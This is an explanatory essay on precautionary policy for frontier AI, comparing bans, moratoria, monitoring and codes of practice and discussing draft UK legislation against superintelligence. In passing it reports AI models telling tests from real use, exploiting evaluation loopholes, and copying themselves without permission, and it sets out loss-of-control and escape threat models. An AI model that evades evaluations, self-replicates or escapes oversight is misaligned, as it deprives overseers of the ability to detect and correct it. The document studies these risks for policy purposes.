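# Comparing precautionary measures for frontier AI: bans, moratoria, monitoring and codes of practice

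## What precaution means and which measures are being compared

A precautionary measure is a step that someone takes against a possible harm before knowing whether the harm is real. Governments have taken such steps over chemicals, fishing and food, and people now debate whether to take them over the most capable artificial intelligence (AI). Policymakers who think that these systems may cause grave harm can choose from four main measures: banning some kinds of AI, agreeing on an international moratorium, monitoring developers regularly, or holding the industry to a code of practice. The measures differ in what they stop and whom they burden, and accepting the case for precaution does not settle which one to use.

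### The technology and its risks

General-purpose AI is the broadest term in this debate. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the evidence that over 100 experts helped guide, uses it for models and systems that can perform a wide variety of tasks. These include the models behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, which other companies also build into their own products. Frontier AI means the most capable models at a given time, so a model drops out of the category as newer ones overtake it. Experimental AI means a model that its developer is still training or testing, or that only the developer's own staff use.

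One model can be all of these at once. Suppose a company finishes training a frontier model in March, lets its engineers write code with it until June, and then sells access to the public. The model is experimental until June, and a rule about release would not apply to it until then. Some proposals also concern superintelligence, which usually means AI that far exceeds human ability across most tasks, though legal drafts define it differently.

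Severe harm could come from misuse, loss of control, or effects that accumulate across society. Security analyses by AI companies, summarised by Bengio and colleagues, indicate that malicious actors and groups with links to states are already using AI tools in cyberattacks. Loss of control means that an AI system acts against the wishes of the people responsible for it and they cannot stop or correct it. The recent evidence on loss of control consists of warning signs. Models now more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations, so a developer could miss a dangerous ability before release.

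Harm that accumulates across society cannot be traced to a single actor or event. Bengio and colleagues include effects on jobs and human autonomy in this category. The concern carries weight because adoption has recently been so fast. By February 2026, at least 700 million people were using leading AI systems every week. At that scale, a small loss of skill or income per person would add up to a large total loss, though no regulator could identify the use that caused it.

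Some of these harms have already happened and others may never happen. That leaves policymakers with what Bengio and colleagues call an "evidence dilemma". Acting early can entrench measures that do not work, but waiting for conclusive data may leave society open to serious damage. The precautionary principle is meant to guide governments in that position.

### Two versions of the precautionary principle

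The precautionary principle grew out of regret over earlier delays in acting on hazards. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* gives the example of asbestos. Regulators disregarded the chance that it caused lung disease because nobody had proved the link, and when the proof arrived it was often too late to prevent severe damage. *Five charges against the precautionary principle* (Sandin, Peterson and colleagues, 2002) traces the idea back at least to German environmental legislation of the 1970s. It also distinguishes precaution, which deals with hazards that science has not established, from prevention, which deals with those it has. Measures against AI-written scams are therefore prevention by now, whereas measures against loss of control are precaution in the strict sense.

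Lawyers and philosophers usually start from two formulations of precaution. The first is Principle 15 of the United Nations' 1992 *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development*. Under it, states facing threats of "serious or irreversible damage" may not cite "lack of full scientific certainty" as a reason for postponing cost-effective measures to prevent environmental degradation.

The second formulation came out of a conference at Wingspread, the headquarters of the Johnson Foundation, in January 1998. According to the Science and Environmental Health Network's *Wingspread Conference on the Precautionary Principle* (1998), the 32 participants included treaty negotiators, activists and scholars from the United States, Canada and Europe. They stated that when an activity threatens human health or the environment, "precautionary measures should be taken" even if scientists have not fully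 established some of the causal links. They also stated that whoever proposes the activity, rather than the public, should bear the burden of proof.

Rio limits the arguments that a government may use, while Wingspread requires it to act. Sandin and colleagues therefore think it misses the point to call Rio the weak version and Wingspread the strong one, as people often do. Turner and Hartzell (2004), in *The Lack of Clarity in the Precautionary Principle*, show that someone who takes no precautions at all still conforms to Rio, so long as they do not offer scientific uncertainty as the excuse. A minister who refuses to regulate AI because the science is unsettled would go against Rio's reasoning, but one who refuses because regulation would drive companies abroad would not.

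Wingspread's second demand, about the burden of proof, matters most while the evidence is missing. Usually a regulator has to show that a model is dangerous before halting it, and the developer can carry on in the meantime. If the burden shifts, the developer has to wait until it has shown that the model is safe. Critics have objected that nobody can prove safety with certainty and that such a rule would stop all progress. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats this as a misreading, since the proponent of an activity has to meet only a set standard of proof. That is a fair reply, but the dispute then becomes how high the standard should be, which the Wingspread statement does not specify. Shifting the burden also gives developers a reason to look for information about the risks, which they may prefer not to know about when they have the benefit of the doubt.

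Neither text mentions AI, and Rio covers only the environment. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (Druzin, Boute and Ramsden, 2025) argues that precaution has since grown into a general principle of international law. On this reading, states already have a duty, under the human right to life, to regulate AI that might cause human extinction. However, *Regulating scientific and technological uncertainty* (Botes, 2023) notes that there is still no global consensus on the principle's status in international law. A parliament can adopt a precautionary rule for AI without settling that question, but it then has to decide what the rule requires.

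### The part that most versions leave open

Most versions of the precautionary principle that prescribe action, rather than limit arguments, share a structure that the philosopher Per Sandin set out in 1999. Sandin and colleagues restate it as a conditional: if there is a threat, and the threat is uncertain, then some kind of action is mandatory. The conditional has four parts: the threat, the uncertainty, the action and the word "mandatory", which Sandin called the command in 1999 and which sets the rule's force. A weaker command might only permit the action. Turner and Hartzell report a similar scheme from the philosopher Neil Manson, with three parts: a damage condition, a knowledge condition and a remedy.

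A case from 2025 shows that the structure is incomplete until it specifies the action. Several AI companies tested new models before release and could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices to develop biological weapons. The threat is a biological attack, and the uncertainty is that the tests neither confirmed nor excluded the danger. If the command is "mandatory", the rule requires some action, but a reader still does not know whether the company must delete the model, keep it in the laboratory until better tests exist, report the result to a public body, or release it with protections. Bengio and colleagues record that the companies decided for themselves and released the models with additional safeguards.

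Precaution can take many forms besides prohibition. Manson's list of possible remedies runs from stopping the activity to funding research on alternatives. Turner and Hartzell point out that "precautionary measure" can mean abstaining from an activity, making the harm less likely, reducing its size, or arranging in advance to repair it. The Health Council of the Netherlands' *Prudent precaution* (2008) warns against equating precaution with prohibition. A government may also impose restrictions, set preconditions, develop alternatives, acquire more knowledge, or decide to do nothing, either temporarily or permanently.

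The economist Alan Randall, quoted in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives a general rule relating a level of evidence (*E*), a level of threat (*T*) and a level of remedy (*R*). If the evidence that an activity poses a threat greater than *T* is stronger than *E*, the remedy should be more potent than *R*. Two governments could agree on *E* and *T* for frontier AI but set *R* so differently that one demanded annual reports and the other forbade training. Both could truthfully say that they were following the precautionary principle.

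Writing "take the most effective measure" into the rule does not close the gap either. Turner and Hartzell consider this amendment and argue that the principle applies where people do not understand the causes of the harm, which makes it hard to tell which measure would work best. This difficulty does arise for loss of control, because experts disagree about how it would happen. But it does not make every choice of measure arbitrary, because people can know some things about a measure (whom it binds, what it costs, whether anyone can enforce it) even when they understand the threat poorly. The Wingspread statement calls for this kind of inquiry, since it requires whoever applies the principle to examine "the full range of alternatives, including no action".

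### The four measures

A **ban** is a legal prohibition with no planned end date. *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (Perrigo, 2026) reports that bills before lawmakers in Britain and the United States would impose such a ban on superintelligent AI.

A **moratorium** is a halt that ends on a set date or once a stated condition holds. The best-known proposal is the open letter of March 2023 that called for a six-month pause in AI development, but Druzin and colleagues note that "there was no pause". A statute that forbids training "until scientists agree on a safety test" is a moratorium even if its sponsors call it a ban, because it includes a condition for ending the halt.

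**Monitoring** is the regular collection of information about developers, models, computing power and incidents by someone with a right to receive it. It restrains nobody directly, but it can lead to restraint if a law names a trigger, meaning an observable event or threshold at which a stronger measure takes effect or an existing one lapses.

A **code of practice** is a written set of safety practices for a whole sector. Developers may follow it voluntarily, or a law may give it force. A code changes how developers behave, for example by requiring tests before release. Monitoring gives outsiders information, but the two overlap because many codes include a promise to report.

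Lawmakers can combine these measures. According to Botes, the European Union's draft AI law of April 2021 banned systems that posed an unacceptable risk, put monitoring and transparency duties on high-risk systems, and encouraged codes of conduct for the rest. The draft sorted AI by risk. A law can also sort it by the stage in a model's life at which a duty begins, which makes a large difference for frontier AI. The stages, in order, are training, internal use by the developer's staff, release to customers or the public, and use by them. Experimental AI exists only in the first two stages. The table describes the typical form of each measure, and particular laws and treaties may differ.

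| Measure | Stage it binds | Who must act | How long it lasts | What happens on breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ban | Chiefly training; it can extend to internal use, release and use | A legislature passes it, developers obey it, and a regulator or prosecutor enforces it | Until repeal | Court orders to stop, fines or criminal penalties |
| International moratorium | Training beyond an agreed limit; work with existing models may continue | States agree on it and bind developers through national law | Until the set date, or until the condition holds | National penalties for a developer; for a state, whatever the agreement provides, with the risk that other states resume too |
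| Regular monitoring | Potentially all four stages | Developers and owners of large computing centres report; a public body or independent evaluator reads and checks | Indefinitely, at fixed intervals and after incidents | Penalties for missing or false reports; a worrying report halts nothing unless a trigger applies |
| Code of practice | Mostly release and use; a demanding code also covers training and internal use | Developers follow it; an industry or public body drafts and revises it | Until the next revision | Under a voluntary code, criticism or expulsion; under a code with legal force, the penalties in the law behind it |

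A government that worries mainly about criminals with access to a public chatbot can do a good deal at the last two stages. If it fears that a model will escape its developer's control during testing, it needs a measure that applies inside the laboratory, because a rule that takes effect at release comes too late.

### How the comparison proceeds

Each of the four measures may turn out to be *prima facie* ("at first sight") justified. This means that it passes the first tests of justification, though another measure may still prove better on comparison. For example, a landlord who notices a crack under a tenant's balcony has good reason to lock the balcony door. Nobody knows whether the balcony is about to fall, but the crack is real evidence and a fall could kill someone. Locking the door is prima facie justified, but it may not be the best response. The landlord could take the balcony down,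 keep the door locked until an engineer has looked, measure the crack every week, or ask the tenant to let no more than two people out at a time. There are reasons for each of these, so the landlord can choose well only by comparing them with each other and with leaving the balcony alone.

Earlier writers on precaution have proposed procedures for this. Joel Tickner, who took part in the Wingspread conference, devised one in 2001 with six steps; the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes how it moves from defining the problem, through the people involved, the allocation of responsibility, the likely effects and the alternatives, to the choice of a measure, which stays open to revision. For frontier AI the comparison takes five steps:

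1. Test whether a precautionary measure is justified at all, given the seriousness of the threat and the quality of the evidence.
2. Specify each measure closely enough to judge it: the models it covers, the stage at which it begins, and the means of verification, by which one party checks that another is keeping to the rules.
3. Estimate what each measure would gain and what it would cost, with inaction as the baseline.
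4. Rank the measures in a way that allows for the uncertainty in those estimates.
5. Decide how to act when people disagree about the ranking. The answer may be a package, meaning several measures together or in a planned order, with triggers for moving from one to the next.

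## Testing whether a precautionary measure is justified at all

A government cannot compare every conceivable measure against frontier AI, so it first needs a shortlist. It can make one by asking three questions about each proposal. Would the harm that the proposal is meant to prevent be serious or irreversible (the threat test)? Is there enough evidence that the harm could happen (the evidence test)? Would the measure reduce the threat without imposing a disproportionate burden or creating another threat as grave (the measure test)? A proposal that passes all three tests is *prima facie* justified and goes on the shortlist. The threat and evidence tests depend only on the harm, so a government runs them once for each harm it fears. The measure test depends on the details of the proposal, so one form of moratorium can pass it while another fails.

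Much of the detail comes from the *Communication from the Commission on the precautionary principle* (2000). It explains how the European Commission, the European Union's executive body, would handle possible dangers to the environment and to the health of people, animals and plants. It applies to AI only by analogy, except where the harm is itself a danger to health, such as a biological attack. The Commission would invoke precaution only after someone has identified a possible harm and scientists have evaluated the available data but remain uncertain about the risk.

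### The threat

The Rio Declaration refers to "serious or irreversible damage" without defining either adjective, and later writers often don't define them either. A review of Daniel Steel's *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews criticizes Steel for relying on words such as "catastrophic" without explaining them. Steel seems to count damage as irreversible if recovery takes a long time, and the reviewer asks how long it would have to take.

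A government has to set its own thresholds for what counts as a catastrophe. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) defined one, for a survey of experts, as more than 1 million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial loss, or civilisation-scale damage to things like democratic norms. The financial threshold was first set at $10 billion, but Saeri and colleagues raised it because some AI risks already cause more damage than that each year. They also concede that harms at these thresholds may not be equally bad, since a permanent authoritarian regime might be closer in severity to 100 million deaths than to 1 million. The type of harm matters for the choice of measure because deaths are irreversible, while an economy can recover from a $100 billion loss, so a government should say which harm it is acting against.

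Some harms from AI are hard to reverse because once a developer publishes a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves), anyone can keep a copy, and no authority can recall every copy. Other harms build up slowly. The European Commission tells decision-makers to consider effects that may surface only after ten or twenty years, since people can reduce such risks only at the time of exposure.

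Whether a threat is serious enough to justify precaution may depend on whether the people at risk have consented, as well as on its size. Bermejo-Luque and Rodríguez-Alcázar (2023), in *Justifying the Precautionary Principle as a political principle*, respond to critics who think that boldness is as reasonable as caution when nobody knows the odds. They agree that people may sometimes put gains before safety, but think that precaution becomes obligatory when the risk falls on others who have not consented to it. In an example they borrow from two other philosophers, someone may choose to play Russian roulette, but may not play it with the gun at another person's head, however small the chance of a shot. On this view, a developer cannot defend a dangerous experiment on the grounds that its own staff accept the risk. However, lack of consent cannot settle the matter by itself, because a regulation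 that delays a useful medicine also harms people who never agreed to the delay.

### The evidence

Under the Commission's guidance, a government may act without proof of cause and effect or a numerical estimate of the probability of harm. It should also take account of a minority view among scientists if those who hold it are credible and reputable. But precaution never justifies an arbitrary decision, so a bare possibility of harm is not enough.

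For the gravest AI risks, much of the available evidence is expert judgement. Saeri and colleagues collected such judgements with the Delphi method, in which experts give anonymous estimates, read one another's reasons and revise. They recruited 272 experts from 37 countries and ran three rounds between September and November 2025. Each expert rated only risks within their expertise, so between 34 and 163 people judged each of the 24 risks. For each risk, experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, over the next five years under two scenarios. Under "business as usual", organisations and governments take no additional AI-specific steps, while under "pragmatic mitigations" they make cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks.

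The average chance of catastrophe under business as usual was at least 10% for 18 of the 24 risks. With pragmatic mitigations, five risks stayed above 10% and none fell below 5%. The table gives the averages for the five risks the experts considered most severe under business as usual.

| Risk | Chance of catastrophe by 2030, business as usual (95% confidence interval) | With pragmatic mitigations |
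|---|---|---|
| AI with dangerous capabilities | 21.5% (16.9–26.4%) | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% (15.1–27.5%) | 12% |
| Concentration of power | 18.0% (12.1–24.8%) | 11% |
| Competition among developers or states | 16.6% (12.0–21.6%) | 7% |
| False or misleading information | 12.8% (8.9–18.1%) | Between 5% and 10% |

Environmental harm (12%) and inequality and unemployment (11%) also stayed above 10% with mitigations. The figure for misaligned AI, which pursues goals that conflict with human ones, fell by eight points to 9%.

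These numbers may well be too high. Some of the experts nominated themselves, and volunteers for a survey on AI risk may worry more than their colleagues do. Specialists also tend to give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than forecasters with good records do. Earlier forecasting tournaments produced estimates of only 0.01% to 0.35% by 2030, though for a much worse catastrophe, such as 800 million deaths. The 24 figures also can't be added together, because the categories overlap, as MIT Sloan's press release on the study, *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026), points out. But even if the experts overstated the danger from AI capabilities tenfold, about a 2% chance of catastrophe in five years would remain, and a government would still have to decide whether that is enough to justify precautionary measures.

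The philosopher Huw Price (2024) argues in *Big bang, low bar* that the worse a possible disaster is, the more improbable it must be before we can safely ignore it. Simple arithmetic supports this. If a measure costs $1 billion and would certainly avert a loss of $10 billion, it pays for itself once the chance of the loss exceeds 10%. If the loss would be $10 trillion, the threshold falls to one in 10,000. Price adds that when one error would do more harm than another, the burdens of proof should be unequal too. Emergency departments admit many patients who turn out to be well, because missing a heart attack is worse than a false alarm. By the same reasoning, dismissing a risk of human extinction requires a much stronger case than investigating it. Price suggests the rate of serious accidents in commercial aviation, about one in 10 million flights, as a crude upper limit on acceptable risk.

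One objection is that people could then block anything by imagining a large enough disaster. Price replies that decision-makers should rely on the expertise of those who raise the alarm, and that the probabilities put forward for AI are far from tiny. This answers people who would ignore the risk, but it does not show that the same low probability should be enough to justify every measure. If the measure in the example cost $1 trillion instead of $1 billion, it would take a 10% chance of the $10 trillion loss to justify it. The same evidence can therefore justify compulsory reporting without justifying a ban.

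Experimental evidence has begun to supplement expert judgement. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026), in *Reply to Boudry*, apply Rio's wording to AI systems that could copy themselves and evolve. They cite experiments in which AI systems replicated without explicit instructions and exploited security weaknesses to copy themselves without permission. Their critic, Boudry, agrees that uncontrolled evolution would be a grave threat but thinks they overstate how near it is. This disagreement over timing does not mean the concern fails the evidence test, since credible scientists can point to observations that support it. Müller and colleagues also want governments to prepare for the worst outcome that experts consider possible, which is one of several rules for ranking measures.

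The result of the evidence test also depends on how much activity the test covers. In *AI Survival Stories, Types of Risk, and the Precautionary Principle*, the philosopher Kate Vredenburgh takes up a distinction between decisive and accumulative risks. A decisive risk is a risk of sudden catastrophe, such as a nuclear war. An accumulative risk grows as many AI systems gradually weaken the institutions that people depend on, until a shock makes those institutions collapse. Banks became fragile in this way before the financial crisis. They held less and less cash in reserve, but the weakness stayed hidden because they could borrow from one another.

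An accumulative risk builds up over many decisions, and perhaps none of them would trigger precaution on its own. Vredenburgh points out that sudden catastrophes can raise the same problem if each slightly more advanced model adds a little to the danger. For example, a regulator might act on any activity with more than a 5% chance of catastrophe. Fifty models that each carried an independent 0.2% chance would together carry a chance of about 9.5%, but the regulator would approve them all if it judged them one by one. Price's aviation benchmark has a similar gap because it is a rate per flight, and Price does not say whether the equivalent unit for AI is a model, a year or the whole technology.

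Vredenburgh thinks the precautionary principle does not itself fix the scope, and doubts that politicians will choose a wide one. The Commission's rule against discrimination gives them a reason to do so. It requires regulators to treat comparable cases alike, so a regulator that approves one model because the extra risk is small must also approve every similar model. The regulator should therefore weigh the evidence for the whole class.

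### Whether states are free to do nothing

Even if a threat passes both tests, the Commission regards the acceptable level of risk as a political choice, so a government is free to accept the danger. Druzin and colleagues, who treat precaution as a general principle of international law, deny that states have this freedom when the risk is human extinction. They observe that experts disagree about the probability of extinction from AI but generally agree that it is above zero. They conclude that states may not use uncertainty as a reason to wait when delay could cause irreversible harm. The duty to regulate also rests on human rights law, which obliges states to actively protect life as well as not to take it. Druzin and colleagues think existing law leaves a gap, since neither the European Union's AI Act nor the Council of Europe's 2024 treaty on AI directly addresses extinction.

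The claim about international law is the easiest to contest. The Commission did call precaution a "full-fledged and general principle of international law" in 2000, but it had an interest in saying so because it wanted trading partners to accept European health and environmental rules. More than twenty years later, Botes found no global consensus on the point.

Another difficulty is that a risk above zero is a very easy condition to meet. Munthe (2020), in *Precautionary Principle*, rejects the theologian Hans Jonas's proposal for an absolute ban on risking the extermination of humanity. Munthe argues that every option carries some slight risk of this kind, so the ban would rule out all of them. Druzin and colleagues avoid this result by requiring states to reduce the risk but not to eliminate it. As a result, however, many different laws would satisfy the duty. A state could comply by passing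 a ban, joining a moratorium or making developers report to a regulator, but probably not by leaving the industry to write a voluntary code.

### The measure

Most of the Commission's criteria concern the measure itself. The central one is proportionality, which means that a measure should match the government's chosen level of protection and should not aim at zero risk. The Commission says that a total ban may be disproportionate in some cases and "the sole possible response" in others, without specifying which. It requires decision-makers to consider less restrictive alternatives that would protect people equally well, such as tighter controls, provisional limits or safer substitutes. A ban is therefore proportionate only when no such alternative exists. Filters and account checks may be enough against scams written with a chatbot, but they would not contain a system that nobody could control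 once it existed.

In *The Precautionary Principle, Safety Regulation, and AI* (2024), the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, proposes regulating specific applications of AI case by case, as a lighter alternative to general rules. It argues that current AI regulation grew out of methods for managing an older kind of AI, which analysed large sets of data, and that these methods do not suit the models behind chatbots. This case-by-case approach works well where the danger comes from how AI is used. A medical regulator can test an AI tool for reading scans against the standards it already applies to other equipment, and gains little from a rule about all large models. The approach does not work for experimental AI, which may have no application yet. A regulator of hospitals or banks could not prevent a model from escaping its developer's control during testing.

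Two further criteria are non-discrimination and consistency. Non-discrimination means treating comparable situations alike, so a rule that bound foreign developers but spared domestic ones with equally capable models would fail. Consistency means that a measure should resemble those governments already use in equivalent areas where the science is complete. Medicines are a reasonable comparison. According to the American Enterprise Institute, American regulators require laboratory and supervised human trials before they approve a drug, and surveillance continues after its release. A similar approval system for frontier models would be consistent with that practice. A permanent ban on all of them would be much harsher, and its supporters would need to explain why AI differs from drugs.

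The Commission also expects governments to compare the benefits and drawbacks of acting and of not acting, in both the short and the long term. Besides money, the comparison covers whether a measure works and whether the public accepts it, and health carries more weight than economic interests. Governments should then review the measure as the science develops, and keep it as long as the data remain inconclusive and the risk remains too high for society to bear. A fixed six-month pause fits this approach poorly because it would end on schedule even if researchers had learned nothing. A halt that lasts until a reliable safety test exists fits better, provided that someone funds the research. A legislature that passes a ban can still commit to reviewing it.

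The Commission is more cautious about shifting the burden of proof than the Wingspread participants were. EUR-Lex's *The precautionary principle*, an official summary, explains that consumers usually have to show that a product on the European market is dangerous, except for medicines, pesticides and food additives. Authorities may shift the burden to a producer as a precaution, but only after examining the case. A government that followed this approach could require the developer of a new frontier model to show that the model is safe, without requiring the same of every small company that builds on an older one.

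### The objection that precaution forbids everything

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2003), in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, argues that no strong version of the principle can guide a choice between measures. Every option creates some risk, including regulation and inaction, so a rule against creating risks forbids them all. Sunstein thinks people overlook this because they feel losses more keenly than missed gains and tend to look at one danger at a time. For frontier AI, a rule against anything that might cost many lives would forbid both training a new model, which might help someone build a weapon, and stopping the training, which might delay a vaccine. The philosopher Christian Munthe, in *The Price of Precaution*, gives AI as an example of a technology that may be necessary to prevent other extreme risks, so halting it could itself create an extreme risk.

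The rule is paralyzing partly because it is so broad. According to the Cato Institute's *Paralyzing Principle*, the strong version covers more than threats of serious or irreversible damage. The threat test narrows it, since lower profits for AI companies would no longer count against a measure. A minimum standard of evidence narrows it further. But Steel, in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle*, shows that even with such a standard, the rule contradicts itself when there is equally good evidence that the precaution would do serious harm, because it then recommends both taking the precaution and avoiding it. Steel also rejects the idea that decision-makers should consider only the danger that prompted the precaution. Doctors who give antibiotics before surgery to prevent an infection, for example, still have to think about resistant bacteria.

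Steel's own reply is to define proportionality by two conditions, consistency and efficiency. Consistency requires that the version of the principle used to justify a precaution, with Manson's three parts (damage, knowledge and remedy) filled in, does not also recommend against that precaution. This differs from the Commission's criterion of the same name. Efficiency requires choosing the least costly of the precautions that meet the first condition. According to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Steel applies this to climate change, which could severely harm many millions of people. An effective carbon tax would reduce world output by an estimated 1% to 3.5% by 2050. Steel counts the harm from climate change as a catastrophe but not the loss of output, so a rule against catastrophes can recommend the tax without also forbidding it.

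Whether the precautionary principle supports a moratorium on frontier AI depends on how the principle is worded. Steel gives the example of a rule to ban any activity that might possibly lead to irreversible harm. Training frontier models might lead to such harm, but so might a moratorium, by delaying a treatment that would have saved lives, so the rule would ban both. A more demanding version would require states to halt an activity if credible evidence indicates at least a 1% chance that it will kill a million people within five years, and to keep it halted until a reliable safety test exists. A supporter of the moratorium can offer expert estimates and experiments as evidence against continued training. To defeat the moratorium under the same rule, an opponent would need comparable evidence that the halt itself would kill a million people.

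Whether there is such evidence against a halt depends on how the halt is designed. If people can go on using existing models, they lose only what future models would have added, and they lose less in a one-year halt than in a ten-year one. The case against a halt is strongest when only one country halts, because developers elsewhere would continue and the least careful of them might take the lead, which could increase the danger the halt was meant to reduce. An international moratorium with working verification avoids most of this problem and passes the test, but only provisionally, because Saeri and colleagues did not ask their experts about the side effects of mitigations. If a survey counts as evidence of the threat, an equally good survey that found harmful side effects would count as evidence against the moratorium.

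Steel's reply defeats the claim that precaution must always contradict itself, but it does not settle which version a government should adopt. Munthe (2015) makes this criticism in *Precaution, bioethics and normative justification*, arguing that consistency and efficiency select among measures only once someone has chosen a version, and that very different versions can all yield measures that pass. For example, a government could require a 1% or a 20% chance of harm before acting, and could count deaths alone or financial losses too. Efficiency also needs a further condition, because the cheapest measure will usually be the weakest. The Commission adds one by comparing only alternatives that give equivalent protection.

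Munthe argues that both precaution and the lack of it have moral drawbacks. Recklessness exposes people to harm, while precaution deprives them of benefits and creates other risks. Waiting for better information has drawbacks too. Munthe describes two ways of weighing these drawbacks. Under risk neutrality, a possible harm and a possible benefit cancel out if they are equally large and equally likely. The other approach gives harm extra weight, so if one option already offers people an acceptable mix of risks and prospects, it is worth giving up some further benefit to avoid a riskier option. Compared with a risk-neutral government, one that took this second view and thought life with today's models acceptable would have an extra reason to delay more powerful ones.

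### The four measures put to the tests

The outcome for each measure depends on the threat. The table covers a sudden catastrophe that kills a million people or more, through misuse or loss of control, and assumes that the government finds the evidence sufficient. For each measure, it shows one version that fails if it is the only measure and one that goes on the shortlist.

| Measure | Version that fails | Why it fails | Version that passes |
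|---|---|---|---|
| Ban | A permanent ban on all general-purpose AI | It stops uses, such as translation, that lighter rules can make safe enough | A ban on training superintelligence, with regular reviews, if no later control would protect people equally well |
| International moratorium | A halt that nobody can verify | States can secretly continue, so the threat may not shrink | A verified halt to training beyond an agreed limit, with existing models still in use and a condition for ending it |
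| Regular monitoring | Voluntary reports on released models | They miss training and internal use, and nobody has to act on them | Compulsory reports from training onwards, with triggers for stronger measures |
| Code of practice | A voluntary code that applies at release | It comes too late for experimental AI, and a developer can leave when safety becomes expensive | A code with legal force that covers training and internal use, with outside checks |

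The ban on superintelligence is the hardest measure to justify. It is justified only if no regulator could stop a dangerous system after training began. If regular tests during training would reveal the danger in time, a system of approvals would give the same protection with less burden, and the ban would be disproportionate. Supporters and opponents of a ban therefore disagree mainly about whether such tests can work.

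Monitoring and codes of practice easily satisfy the limits on burden, but may do too little to reduce the threat. Saeri and colleagues observe that a developer who slows down for safety bears the burden alone while everyone shares the benefit, which is a reason to doubt voluntary promises. A weak measure can still be useful alongside others, for instance when voluntary reports give a regulator the information it needs to draft a binding rule.

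The shortlist would be different if a government were worried about the gradual loss of skills, jobs or trust in institutions. A halt to training would do much less against this threat, because hundreds of millions of people would go on using existing models. Monitoring would be more valuable, but it would have to cover society as well as developers. Vredenburgh recommends adapting the stress tests that central banks use to measure how well banks would withstand a shock. Such tests could reveal that an institution had become fragile before an event exposed it, whereas a measure triggered only by a serious accident might take effect after the damage had become hard to reverse.

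## Banning superintelligence or particular kinds of AI

A ban on training superintelligence can be proportionate only if its text forbids the dangerous systems and allows most others. Its drafters have to decide what to forbid, how to define it, what state of mind makes a breach a crime, and how heavily to punish it. Lawmakers in Britain and the United States made these choices in two bills in September 2026, the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill and the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. The European Union made very different choices in its AI Act of 2024.

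### What a ban can forbid

A ban can forbid a system, a capability, a research method or a use. A ban on a system covers any AI that fits a general description, such as superintelligence. A ban on a capability covers any model that can do a particular dangerous thing, such as breaking into computer networks without help, even if the model is otherwise limited. A ban on a method forbids a way of building AI, such as letting AI systems design their successors. A ban on a use keeps the technology legal but forbids people to do certain things with it.

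Article 5 of the AI Act, as adopted in 2024, prohibits eight uses of AI. Employers and schools may not use AI to infer the emotions of staff or pupils, except for medical or safety reasons, and nobody may build a facial recognition database by scraping images indiscriminately from the internet. The Act also prohibits some kinds of social scoring and predicting that a person will commit a crime from their profile alone. An inspector can check for most of these uses by looking at what an organisation does, without measuring how intelligent its software is. A manipulative system can break the rules through its effects on people even if its maker had another objective. The maximum fine is 35 million euros or 7% of worldwide turnover. *Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* (Ganglani, 2026) describes this as a cost to the company rather than a deterrent aimed at a person.

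These prohibitions apply once someone markets a system, puts it into service or uses it. The Act exempts research, testing and development before that point, so a model's escape from the laboratory during training would not breach Article 5. People who fear loss of control therefore want rules about systems, capabilities and methods, and the British bill contains all three.

### The British bill

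ControlAI, a non-profit organisation that campaigns against the risk of extinction from AI, drafted the bill. Its page *UK ASI Draft Bill* credits the parliamentary lawyer Daniel Greenberg with support. Alex Sobel, a Labour member of parliament, introduced the bill on 8 September 2026. An earlier draft, ControlAI's *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, has the same main parts: new criminal offences, controls on precursors to superintelligence, and a duty on the government to seek a worldwide ban. The law firm Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI* quotes the bill's definition of superintelligence, which differs from the draft's by one word ("capability" instead of "capabilities"). The draft gives the details of the offences, though some of its wording may have changed before the bill reached Parliament.

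Under this definition, an AI system is superintelligent if it can seriously damage British security because it can "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective" the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services or the police. The definition describes the danger directly and does not mention intelligence, which avoids a dispute about how to compare machines with people. However, nobody can safely test a model against an army, so a court would have to infer its power from smaller tasks. The verbs also differ greatly in strength, so a system that could do nothing but hack might qualify if it disabled police computers across the country.

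An earlier proposal from the campaign, ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment*, defined superintelligence differently, as AI that can "autonomously compromise national security, escape human oversight, and upend international stability". A system would have to meet all three conditions, and the police-hacking system might well not meet the last.

Because superintelligence can't be tested for directly, much of the draft deals with "precursor skills" that suggest it is getting closer. The home secretary must list four: attacking computer systems, manipulating people into harmful acts, acquiring financial resources, and developing high-risk technology such as weapons. An AI system counts as having one of these skills only if it can use the skill with little or no real human direction.

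The draft makes it an offence to engage intentionally in activities designed to develop superintelligence or make its development easier. On its own, this would miss a company that tried to build a better programming assistant and produced something uncontrollable, so the draft adds an offence of recklessness. A developer commits this offence if there was a substantial risk that its work could lead to superintelligence, and it either failed to consider that risk properly or went ahead when a reasonable person with the same knowledge and resources would not have. A court would presume a substantial risk if the work had materially improved a precursor skill. The offence is stricter than the usual English test for recklessness, which requires the defendant to have been aware of the risk.

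The home secretary must also prescribe precautions for developers, such as filtering dangerous material out of training data, and must first give Parliament a "precautionary assessment". The assessment must set out the threats, how each precaution would reduce them, why the precautions are adequate together, and why they restrict no more than necessary. The home secretary must review it at least every six months. These requirements closely follow the European Commission's criteria of proportionality and review, but they apply only to the precautions. The ban is much more restrictive, yet it needs no assessment and has no review date.

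A separate offence covers automated AI research, meaning work intended to let AI systems carry out a substantial part of AI research with "material autonomy". A system has this autonomy if it influences the goals, designs or methods of the research and no person has specified or approved them before each important stage. One practical advantage of banning the method is that inspectors can check how a laboratory works more easily than they can tell whether a model could defeat the state.

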